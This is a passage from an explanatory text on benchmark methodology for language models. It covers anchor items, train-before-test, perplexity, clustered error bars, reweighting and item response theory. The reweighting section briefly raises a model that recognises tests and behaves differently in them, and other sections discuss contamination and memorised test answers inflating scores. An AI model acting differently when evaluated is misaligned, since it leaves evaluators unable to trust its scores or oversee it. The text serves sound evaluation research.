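When every round has new items, a lower score may mean a weaker model or a harder test. Suppose model A gets 70% in the first round and model B gets 60% in the second. To find out why, the tester can include the same anchor items in both rounds, alongside the new ones. Suppose A gets 65% of the anchors right. Here are three possible results for B:

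| B's score on new items | B's score on anchors | Explanation for the 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | The second round was harder |
| 60% | 55% | B is weaker than A |
| 60% | 60% | About half of each |

The anchors didn't change, so any difference on them comes from the models. In the last case, B is 5 points worse on the anchors. Subtracting that from the total drop leaves 5 points for the difficulty of the new items. This assumes that a weaker model loses about as many points on the anchors as on the other items. Item response theory, discussed later, makes this adjustment more carefully.

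A small set of anchors isn't enough. Suppose that on 20% of the anchors, one model is right and the other is wrong. With 100 anchors, the 95% margin for the difference between the models is about ±9 points, nearly as large as the drop the tester wants to explain. With 400 anchors, it is about ±4 points.

The anchors also have to appear in both rounds, which conflicts with the rule that a test expires after one use. Suppose the first round's anchors leaked and B trained on them, and memorised answers raised its anchor score from its true level of 55% to 65%. The tester would wrongly conclude that the second round was harder and that B was as good as A. Anchors are therefore safest in offline contests, where no entrant or provider receives them.

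Reusing a model is often easier than reusing a set of items. A tester who still has a copy of A can run it on the second round too. If A scored 60%, that would suggest that the second round was harder, while 70% would suggest that B is weaker. LAFA's baselines allow this comparison because they appear in every round. The organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad could run the 2024 winner on the 2026 problems to learn how much of the rise from 29 to 46 came from better models. Testers can't do this with a commercial model that its provider has withdrawn.

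People can serve the same purpose. In the Metaculus comparison, professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions each season, so an unusually hard set should lower both groups' scores. But an easier set could narrow the gap between them by giving the better group less room to outperform the other, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself prove that the weaker group has improved.

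## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

A model can't have trained on a newly written test item, but it may have trained on thousands of similar ones. If one developer trains a model on a million multiple-choice questions and another on almost none, a new multiple-choice exam will favour the first model, even if the second knows more. An evaluator can correct for this by first giving both models the same practice items, drawn from the same source as the test items. This restores the train-test split that Sculley and colleagues want to abandon.

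### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. Unlike contamination, this breaks no rule. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering, and the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures partly based on benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a paper from Apple, openly did something similar by keeping the tenth of its web text that a classifier rated most similar to benchmark questions.

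Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a worse student who prepared for the exam and a better student who didn't.

To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (models without chat training), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Their main benchmarks were MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and fitted the equation

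$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used to train it, $c_e$ is the point where scores start to rise above chance, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computation.

That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of similar practice.

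Contamination could have produced the original gaps too, so the researchers changed the format of the questions. In the usual MMLU format, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model picks one. In a "cloze" test, the prompt leaves out the options, and the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. We might expect a model that has memorised the questions and answers to do well in both formats, but practice at picking letters helps only in the lettered format. The researchers also tried both formats on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

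| Benchmark | Gap, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gaps are in percentage points between newer and older models. The newer models scored higher only when they had to pick a letter, which is good evidence that their lead came from being better at multiple-choice tests and not simply from more knowledge or more memorized answers.

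In another check, the researchers compared the older models, as released, with fine-tuned copies of the larger ones. At equal computation, the copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had, and the lead again disappeared when both groups were given further practice. This shows that practice is enough to create such a lead, but not that it created the newer models' lead.

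### Why more practice evens things out

Giving every model the same extra practice corrects for differences in earlier practice if practice has diminishing returns. Suppose practice can add at most 20 points to a model's score, and every 10,000 examples close half of the remaining distance to that maximum. A model that has seen no examples gets none of the 20 points, while one that has seen 20,000 gets 15. If both then train on another 50,000, the first has 19.4 of the points and the second 19.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to less than half a point.

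Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for benchmarks to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think a ban on training for benchmarks would be just as impractical, because outsiders can rarely tell what a model was trained on.

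Equal practice also changed how scores grew with size. On MMLU, the older models did no better than chance until their training used about $1.3\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat chance at about $5.6\times10^{20}$ operations, 23 times fewer. Some of the smaller models had apparently failed MMLU because of its format.

### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the correction into a general procedure and tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each pair of model and benchmark, they took these steps:

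1. Divide the benchmark's items into training, validation and test sets, or use the published division, with at most 50,000 training items.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the training set for five passes, once at each of three learning rates (how far each training step changes the model).
3. Keep the version that does best on the validation set.
4. Score that version on the test set.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save computation, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. If fine-tuning didn't help, which was rare, they used the model's original score.

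They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether two rankings agree about which is better:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The rankings match on two pairs (A above B and A above C) and differ on the third, so $\tau=(2-1)/3\approx0.33$. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

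Without fine-tuning, the average tau across the 276 pairs of benchmarks was 0.52. After fine-tuning it was 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. When there are no ties, two benchmarks put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of model pairs in the same order, so the average share they put in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12%. With 61 models, that is a drop from roughly 440 of the 1,830 model pairs to 220.

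Agreement rose most for benchmarks that had seemed unusual. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement for the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Some disagreement between rankings is noise, because many models have nearly equal scores. But even when Zhang and colleagues counted statistically indistinguishable models as tied, giving every model the same preparation raised average agreement from 0.58 to 0.77, so noise explains little of the improvement.

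The choice of benchmarks may have helped the method somewhat. The researchers left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models hadn't improved after fine-tuning. They also left out seven that required written answers, because these took too much computation and were too hard for the smallest models. The results therefore apply mainly to multiple-choice tests on which fine-tuning improves most models.

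### One factor behind most of the scores

The scores of 61 models on 24 benchmarks form a table with 1,464 entries. In principle, each model could have its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. At the other extreme, each model $j$ might have a single overall strength $a_j$, so that its score on benchmark $i$ would be

$$s_{ij}=m_i+b_i\,a_j$$

where $m_i$ is the average score on that benchmark and $b_i$ is how steeply scores on it rise with strength. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the strengths and slopes that fit the table best and reports how much of the variation they explain. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explained 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% after. Among the Qwen models alone, the figures were 74% and 93%.

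They call this factor the models' "potential", and it increases with training compute. That is plausible, but a strong common factor is almost inevitable when the models range from 70 million to about 14 billion parameters. If we tested children aged 4 to 17 in reading, arithmetic and running, the three rankings would agree quite well because the older children would usually do better, but this wouldn't make reading and running the same ability.

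An appendix to the paper compares models of similar size, which is closer to the choice that most users face:

| Parameters (billions) | Average tau, as released | Average tau, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Agreement improved in every group, so the method does more than sort models by size. But for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank only about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Someone choosing between two such models shouldn't rely on a ranking from an unrelated benchmark, even if both models had the same preparation. Agreement also stayed low among the Yi models, at 0.30, possibly because they were all trained with similar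 amounts of computation.

### Perplexity, an IID test still in use

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and the most direct way to test them is to see how well they predict text they haven't trained on. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Because models divide text into tokens differently, Zhang and colleagues instead measured bits per byte, which is the total of $-\log_2 P$ divided by the length of the text in bytes. Pythia-410M scored 0.79 bits per byte on recent scientific abstracts.

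Measuring perplexity on held-out text is a conventional IID evaluation, with documents as the items, when that text comes from the same source as the training text. It requires no answer key or judgment about what counts as a good reply. It also allows tightly controlled comparisons. *Paloma* (2023), a perplexity benchmark, points out that experiments on the same dataset are easier to compare if every model trains on the documents in the same random order.

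Perplexity went out of fashion for ranking models because it didn't seem to predict performance on useful tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this with text from 2025, which none of their models could have seen: 3,366 Wikipedia articles, 6,001 questions from the Stack Exchange websites and 44,384 abstracts. For the models as released, the average tau between perplexity and benchmark rankings was 0.48. When they fine-tuned the models on part of the new text before measuring perplexity, and on each benchmark's training set before testing it, the figure rose to 0.74. (They left out the Gemma models because their software didn't measure perplexity reliably for them.)

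For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning was a good predictor of benchmark rankings afterward (tau = 0.78). This is some of the best evidence for the method, because it shows that fine-tuning didn't simply create the rankings. For models that had already had instruction training, tau was only 0.51. Such training makes models better at answering questions but often worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable way to compare base models but a poor way to choose a finished chatbot, and measuring it requires token probabilities that many companies don't provide.

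### Practising on the test questions without the answers

The original method needs a training set, which many recent benchmarks don't have. Results can also depend on which training set the tester picks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

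Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates various answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first trains on a single problem with a known answer, which mostly teaches it the format. It then trains on the test questions themselves, without the answers. For each question it generates 32 responses, and those that give the most common final answer earn a reward. If 20 of the 32 responses end in "42", training reinforces those 20, whether or not 42 is correct.

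Giving every model the same preparation raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. In a trial with a small model on GSM8K, the whole process took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

Practising on test questions could teach models only those questions, so Wang and Heckel had models practise on 250 maths problems and tested them on 250 others. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, which suggests that the models hadn't just adapted to particular questions. But both halves came from one benchmark, so the check can't show that the gains extend to other kinds of maths. In the semantic duplicate study, training on half of a set of murder mysteries raised scores on the other half but not on a related benchmark.

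The clearest benefit came in a test of medical diagnosis, where models read a patient's records and named the disease. Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B, a model specialised in medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen3 models did about as well as the doctors in an earlier study. A hospital that tested these models only as released would have badly underestimated what they could do with a little adaptation.

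Several research groups had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported large gains on maths problems, 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave the original model and the fine-tuned versions the same practice, the gap nearly disappeared. They conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead.

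The conclusion seems too strong. The scores before practice came from the original papers, not from a rerun under the same conditions. In one comparison of Llama models, the fine-tuned version's score fell from a reported 50.0% to 46.3% after the extra practice, so the two conditions probably differed in other ways. The 300 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems might also teach the original model the same skills that its fine-tuned descendants had learned from other groups' training. Similar scores after practice therefore don't show that the models were equally capable before it.

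The method can also fail outright. Without the first stage, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because unanimous answers always earn the reward. Majority voting doesn't suit code generation, since two correct programs may look different and many samples can share the same bug.

### What equal practice leaves out

A score measured after fine-tuning may describe a model that nobody will use. Suppose a transit agency is choosing between two chatbots. As released, A answers 80% of riders' questions correctly and B answers 70%. After training on the agency's old conversations, A gets 84% and B gets 90%. The agency should choose B if it plans to do this training, and A if it plans to use the chatbot as released. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend using their method alongside direct testing.

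Fine-tuning also requires access to the model, which some companies don't easily allow. Zhang and colleagues reply that "the problem is with the model provider", which may be fair but doesn't help someone who has to evaluate the model now. A weaker form of equal preparation, which anyone can use, is to put five solved examples in the prompt. This raised average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain more than a third as large as the one from fine-tuning.

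It is also unclear how well the results carry over to today's leading models. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, all from before 2025. The earlier study included models with up to 70 billion, but used fewer benchmarks. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) adds a little newer evidence from a more realistic task, repairing software. Four base models received the same 70,000 training examples and ranked in the same order on SWE-bench Verified before and after training. Two random orderings of four models would match one time in 24, and the paper treats the result only as a consistency check. The result also suggests that equal practice sometimes leaves the ranking unchanged.

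Equal practice also cannot undo contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes practice on similar items, which it calls "benchmaxxing", from training on the test items themselves. It reports that 85% of the test items in OpenBookQA, one of the 24 benchmarks above, had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent base model. When shown a few items from a test, some base models wrote out other items from it, with their answers.

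Suppose model A has memorised half the answers to a test and can solve 60% of the other items, while model B has memorised nothing and can solve 70% of all items. A scores 80% and B scores 70%. If equal practice makes each model 10 points better at items it hasn't memorised, A scores 85% and B scores 80%. A still scores higher, although it is worse than B at solving items it hasn't memorised.

Rankings can agree perfectly without measuring anything useful. If every benchmark ranked models by their number of parameters, Kendall's tau between any two would be 1. To show that the rankings are also right, researchers would have to compare them with results from outside the benchmarks, such as how well the models do after companies have adapted them for real work.

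### When to use it instead of a novelty test

Equal practice is the better choice for anyone who plans to train the model further. A developer deciding which version of a partly trained model to continue with, or a hospital choosing an open model to adapt, wants to know how good each one could become, and it hardly matters whether the test problems are new in kind. Equal practice is also better for judging whether a new training method is an improvement. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all their models equal practice, the apparent progress since November 2023 at a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Llama 3 8B was still a practical gain, since it nearly matched the much larger Llama 2 70B and is far cheaper to run.

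A novelty test is better for finding out whether a model can handle a task that nobody prepared it for. Practice beforehand would prevent the tester from measuring this. It would also hide how quickly each model learns, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

Shared preparation can be combined with new test problems to compare models on new problems of a familiar kind. The organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, for example, could train every open model on the problems from earlier rounds and then test them all on the latest ones. Testing on new problems would protect against leaked answers, and training on old ones would even out the models' experience with olympiad questions. The practice problems might not have to come from the same contest, since the multiple-choice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used to prepare models for MMLU also closed the gaps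 on ARC and HellaSwag.

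## Stating what a score is about, and sampling for it

Fresh items and equal preparation address what a model was exposed to before the test, but they don't determine which questions the test should ask. The remaining remedy is for the evaluator to start from the claim they want to make, identify the population of uses it is about, sample from that population, and analyse the results in a way that fits the sampling.

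### Writing down the claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka take a four-step procedure from psychological and educational testing:

1. Define the inference from the score, including its scope.
2. Specify the conditions that would make the inference valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Restrict the inference to what the evidence supports.

They summarise the logic as $M\wedge A\rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. Most benchmark reports leave $A$ unstated.

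Suppose a transit agency's manager says that its chatbot "gets 90% right". A usable version would be that the current chatbot will correctly answer at least 90% of the questions riders type between January and March. A test supports this claim only if its questions are a random sample of what riders will type, the chatbot stays the same, and the graders recognise a correct answer. Questions drawn at random from November's logs represent only what riders typed in November, and fares go up in January. The agency should limit its claim to November's mix of questions or add questions about the new fares.

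The choice of population is partly a judgment about what matters. Suppose 90 riders ask one question each and the chatbot gets 90% of these right, while 10 riders with complicated journeys ask 11 each and it gets 50% of those right. The chatbot answers 68% of questions correctly, but the average rider's success rate is 86%. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations. The logs also leave out people who gave up on the chatbot or never tried it. If the agency plans to close its telephone line, it should sample from callers' questions.

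Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly argue that a policymaker can use a benchmark to choose a weather forecasting model only if the scores reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts. A one-degree error matters much more near freezing, when a council has to decide whether to grit the roads, than on a mild afternoon.

Researchers have argued about these choices for decades. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024, mostly on language technology. One recurring dispute is whether to sample typical inputs or search for failures. They conclude that the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The same answer applies to the argument from novelty, since problems unlike the training data are one possible target population.

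### When the claim is about an ability

Some claims have no log to sample from. A developer who says that a model "reasons well" means more than that it does well on a particular set of questions. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that such a claim requires more than meeting statistical conditions such as independent items and a large enough test. For example, a program could generate 10,000 independent number sequences like 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and ask for the next term. The score would precisely estimate performance on that program's sequences but would still be weak evidence about reasoning.

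Freiesleben recommends starting with a nomological network, a map of how an ability should relate to narrower tasks and to other abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. In one leading theory of human intelligence, for example, reasoning includes continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, but reasoning should be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task on the map. Two separately built benchmarks for the same task should agree, and a score used to choose a model for filling in tax forms should predict how well it fills them in. Finally, the researcher checks whether scores for different abilities correlate as the map predicts.

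If they don't, either the benchmarks or the map could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. He admits that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models, but prefers to start from one because people will read words like "reasoning" in their human sense.

Differences in model size complicate such correlations, as they did for the common factor behind the train-before-test rankings. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main "ability" psychologists' usual factor models extract from benchmark scores is often a proxy for the number of parameters. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than the psychologists' model after accounting for complexity, and it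 predicted scores on left-out tasks better than a method based on scaling laws.

The transit agency can skip all this. Its claim is about riders' questions, and it doesn't have to decide whether answering them takes reasoning.

### Questions that come in groups

Once the evaluator has a population, they need to work out how much information a sample from it contains. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage. A model tends to get these questions right or wrong together, as with the characters from a single writer in Bledsoe's test, so they provide less information than the same number of questions about different passages.

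Suppose each passage has $m$ questions, every score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores from the same passage have correlation $\rho$. The total score for one passage then has variance $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. If the passages are independent, the average over all $n$ questions has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)$$

With independent questions it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The test is therefore worth as much as a smaller one with

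$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions, which is its *effective sample size*. For 500 questions on 100 passages with $\rho=0.3$, this is $500/2.2\approx227$. At 80% accuracy, the usual 95% margin grows from ±3.5 points to ±5.2. If $\rho$ were 0, the test would be worth all 500 questions, and if $\rho$ were 1, only 100.

The formula helps with planning. Spreading the same 500 questions over 250 passages raises the effective size to 385. Writing more questions about the original 100 passages helps much less, because the effective size can never exceed $100/0.3\approx333$. When the unit of sampling is the conversation, the same formula applies to replies. A thousand ten-turn conversations with $\rho=0.3$ contain 10,000 replies but have an effective size of about 2,700.

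Real groups vary in size, and nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists use for the same problem. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average, and the 95% margin is about twice as large.) Write $s_{i,c}$ for the score on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ for the average score. Then

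$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

where $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error. The added sum goes through every pair of questions from the same group. When both scores are above average or both are below, the product is positive and the error bar widens. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

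Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of error bar for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio between them gives the factor by which grouping shrinks the test:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 1,030 questions |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems | 1.88 | 710 questions |
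| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 2,890 questions |

MGSM consists of the same problems in several languages. Its ratio implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28, so a model that solves a problem in one language is more likely, but far from certain, to solve it in another.

Repeated answers to one question also form a group, though they do average out some of the randomness in the model's replies.

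When two models take the same test, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Hard questions lower both scores, and this shared effect cancels in the difference. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of questions. (Miller's worked example says the reduction is a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

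None of these formulas is new. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for computing them, evaluators already had the statistics and mainly lacked a standard implementation.

Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". This is the population $P$ of the first section, but Miller does not describe it. The error bars account only for the randomness of that draw, so they would be just as narrow if the super-population were irrelevant to what users ask.

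### Small tests and hidden groups

The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

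The usual formula clearly fails when a model gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives 100% with a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, gives a much more sensible 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for independent questions, along with a simple Bayesian interval that gives almost the same answer here.

Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem for small tests, since they also rely on the central limit theorem. Of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that includes the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Their Bayesian method had an advantage because they drew the true accuracies from the distribution it assumes. When they changed the distribution, the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as the standard one.

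An evaluator can only correct for known groups. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden groups by embedding every item and computing the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tightly clustered ones. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks tested showed clustering, with values from 0.61 to 0.90, including 0.71 for GSM8K. On four sets of prompts for attacking language models, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

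The second finding is more important than the first, because questions on one subject will nearly always look more alike than random points, and this similarity affects the error bars only if a model tends to get similar questions right or wrong together. The overstatement figures come from prompt sets that people built around known weaknesses, so the overstatement may be smaller on ordinary benchmarks.

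The correction that Llewellyn and colleagues propose changes the estimate as well as the error bars, because it gives every cluster equal weight, whether it contains two prompts or fifty. The corrected score therefore describes a different target population, in which each kind of attack is equally common. For one small model, the estimated success rate on one set of prompts moved from 31% to 26%. Its interval also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%, which is odd because fewer independent samples usually mean a wider interval. This seems to be because the method treats the observed clusters as the only ones there are, so the interval doesn't allow for other kinds of attack that the benchmark might have included.

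Averaging several benchmarks for a leaderboard involves a similar choice of weights, usually made without discussion. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined an average of MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. Because the two benchmarks count equally, GSM8K contributed about 91% of the chance variation in the average for one family of models. They also audited 394 claims that a model on a public leaderboard was better than the one just below it, and found statistical support for only three.

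The chance variation also depends on whether the evaluator imagines drawing new questions on MMLU's existing subjects or drawing new subjects as well. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects, the correlation between the overall scores of related models rose from 0.46 to 0.92. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the subjects on the test should treat each subject as a group.

### Reweighting a test

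An evaluator can sometimes fix a test with the wrong mix of questions without writing any new ones. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and that 70% of the test is easy. Its score is

$$0.7\times95\%+0.3\times50\%=81.5\%$$

If only 40% of the questions in real use are easy, the expected accuracy there is

$$0.4\times95\%+0.6\times50\%=68\%$$

In general, if kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the test and a share $q_k$ of real use, each item of that kind gets the weight $q_k/p_k$. Here an easy question counts as 0.57 of a question and a hard one as two. Pollsters weight responses in the same way when their sample contains too many pensioners.

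Reweighting can reverse a ranking. A second model that gets 85% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones right scores 79% on the test, below the first model. In real use it would get 73% right, 5 points more than the first model.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a smaller group of questions now counts for more. With 700 easy and 300 hard questions, the first model's 95% margin is about ±2.0 points for the test's own mix and ±3.5 after reweighting. The margin would have been ±2.5 if the evaluator had used 400 easy and 600 hard questions from the start, so it is better to sample in roughly the right proportions than to reweight afterwards.

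Reweighting also assumes that the questions of each kind on the test resemble the questions of that kind in real use. If riders' hard questions are full of spelling mistakes and the test's aren't, the 50% may be too high, and weighting by difficulty won't reveal the error. Weights also can't correct for a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because its error rate on the same question then differs between the test and real use.

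No weight can help with a kind of question that the test never sampled. Its share of the test is $p_k=0$, so the weight $q_k/p_k$ would require dividing by zero, and there are no results to multiply by it anyway. Suppose 10% of riders send a photograph of a ticket, the test contains only text, and the model's accuracy on the other 90% is 68%. Its accuracy over all messages is

$$0.9\times68\%+0.1\times a$$

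where $a$ is its unknown accuracy on photographs. The total could be anywhere from 61.2% to 71.2%. More text questions would make the 68% more precise but would leave this 10-point range as it is. Even a small sample of photographs would narrow it.

### Item response theory

So far the hard and easy questions have come with labels. Item response theory, which exam boards have used for decades, estimates difficulty from the answers of many test-takers. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

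$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, $a_j$, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. An item with a wrong answer key typically has low discrimination, because strong models do no better on it than weak ones.

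With $a=1$, a model of ability 1 gets 95% of items with difficulty −2 right and 50% of items with difficulty 1, like the first model above. A model of ability 2 gets 98% and 73%. The better model is ahead by 3 points on the easy items and by 23 on the hard ones.

This is why item response theory improves on the simple use of anchor items, which appear in two rounds of a test. The earlier adjustment assumed that a weaker model loses about as many points on the anchors as on everything else, which would be badly wrong if the anchors were easy and the new items hard. With item response theory, the evaluator uses the anchors to put both rounds on one scale and then compares abilities. To convert an ability into an expected accuracy for a population of items, the evaluator averages the formula over the difficulties and discriminations of those items.

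The theory also shows which items are worth asking. The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

$$I=a_j^2\,P(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer. For $a=1$, an item that the model has a 50% chance of getting right provides 0.25, while one that it has a 95% chance of getting right provides less than 0.05. Five very easy questions therefore reveal less than one well-matched question.

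*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this to build adaptive tests. It estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the published results of 102 language models. To test a new model, the program repeatedly asks the question that is most informative given its current estimate of the model's ability, then updates that estimate after each answer.

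They tried the adaptive test on six models at many points during training. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another meant to test the same ability. With ten items per benchmark, the prediction was off by an average of 20.0 places for plain accuracy on random items and 10.1 for the adaptive test. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3, so the adaptive test helps most when evaluators can run only a few items. Its scores also fluctuated less from one point in training to the next. It included about one mislabelled question in every hundred 100-item sessions, compared with 75 for random selection.

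An adaptive test doesn't sample questions at random. If it works well, every model gets around half the questions right, so the raw score can't separate models and comparisons depend on the fitted formula. That formula represents a model's ability on each benchmark as a single number and assumes that the model's answers are independent given that ability. Grouped questions violate this assumption. The formula also becomes outdated as models improve. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer all look equally hard, so the test can't distinguish well between newer models that can answer some of them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the formula regularly.

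### Rating items by what they demand

Item response theory can't predict success on an item that no model has tried. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) attempts this by rating what each item requires. It introduces 18 rubrics, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover an item's unusualness and length. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

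For example, in one classic puzzle, the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The puzzle might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 on a scale and an item demands 4, the evaluator can expect the model to fail and explain why.

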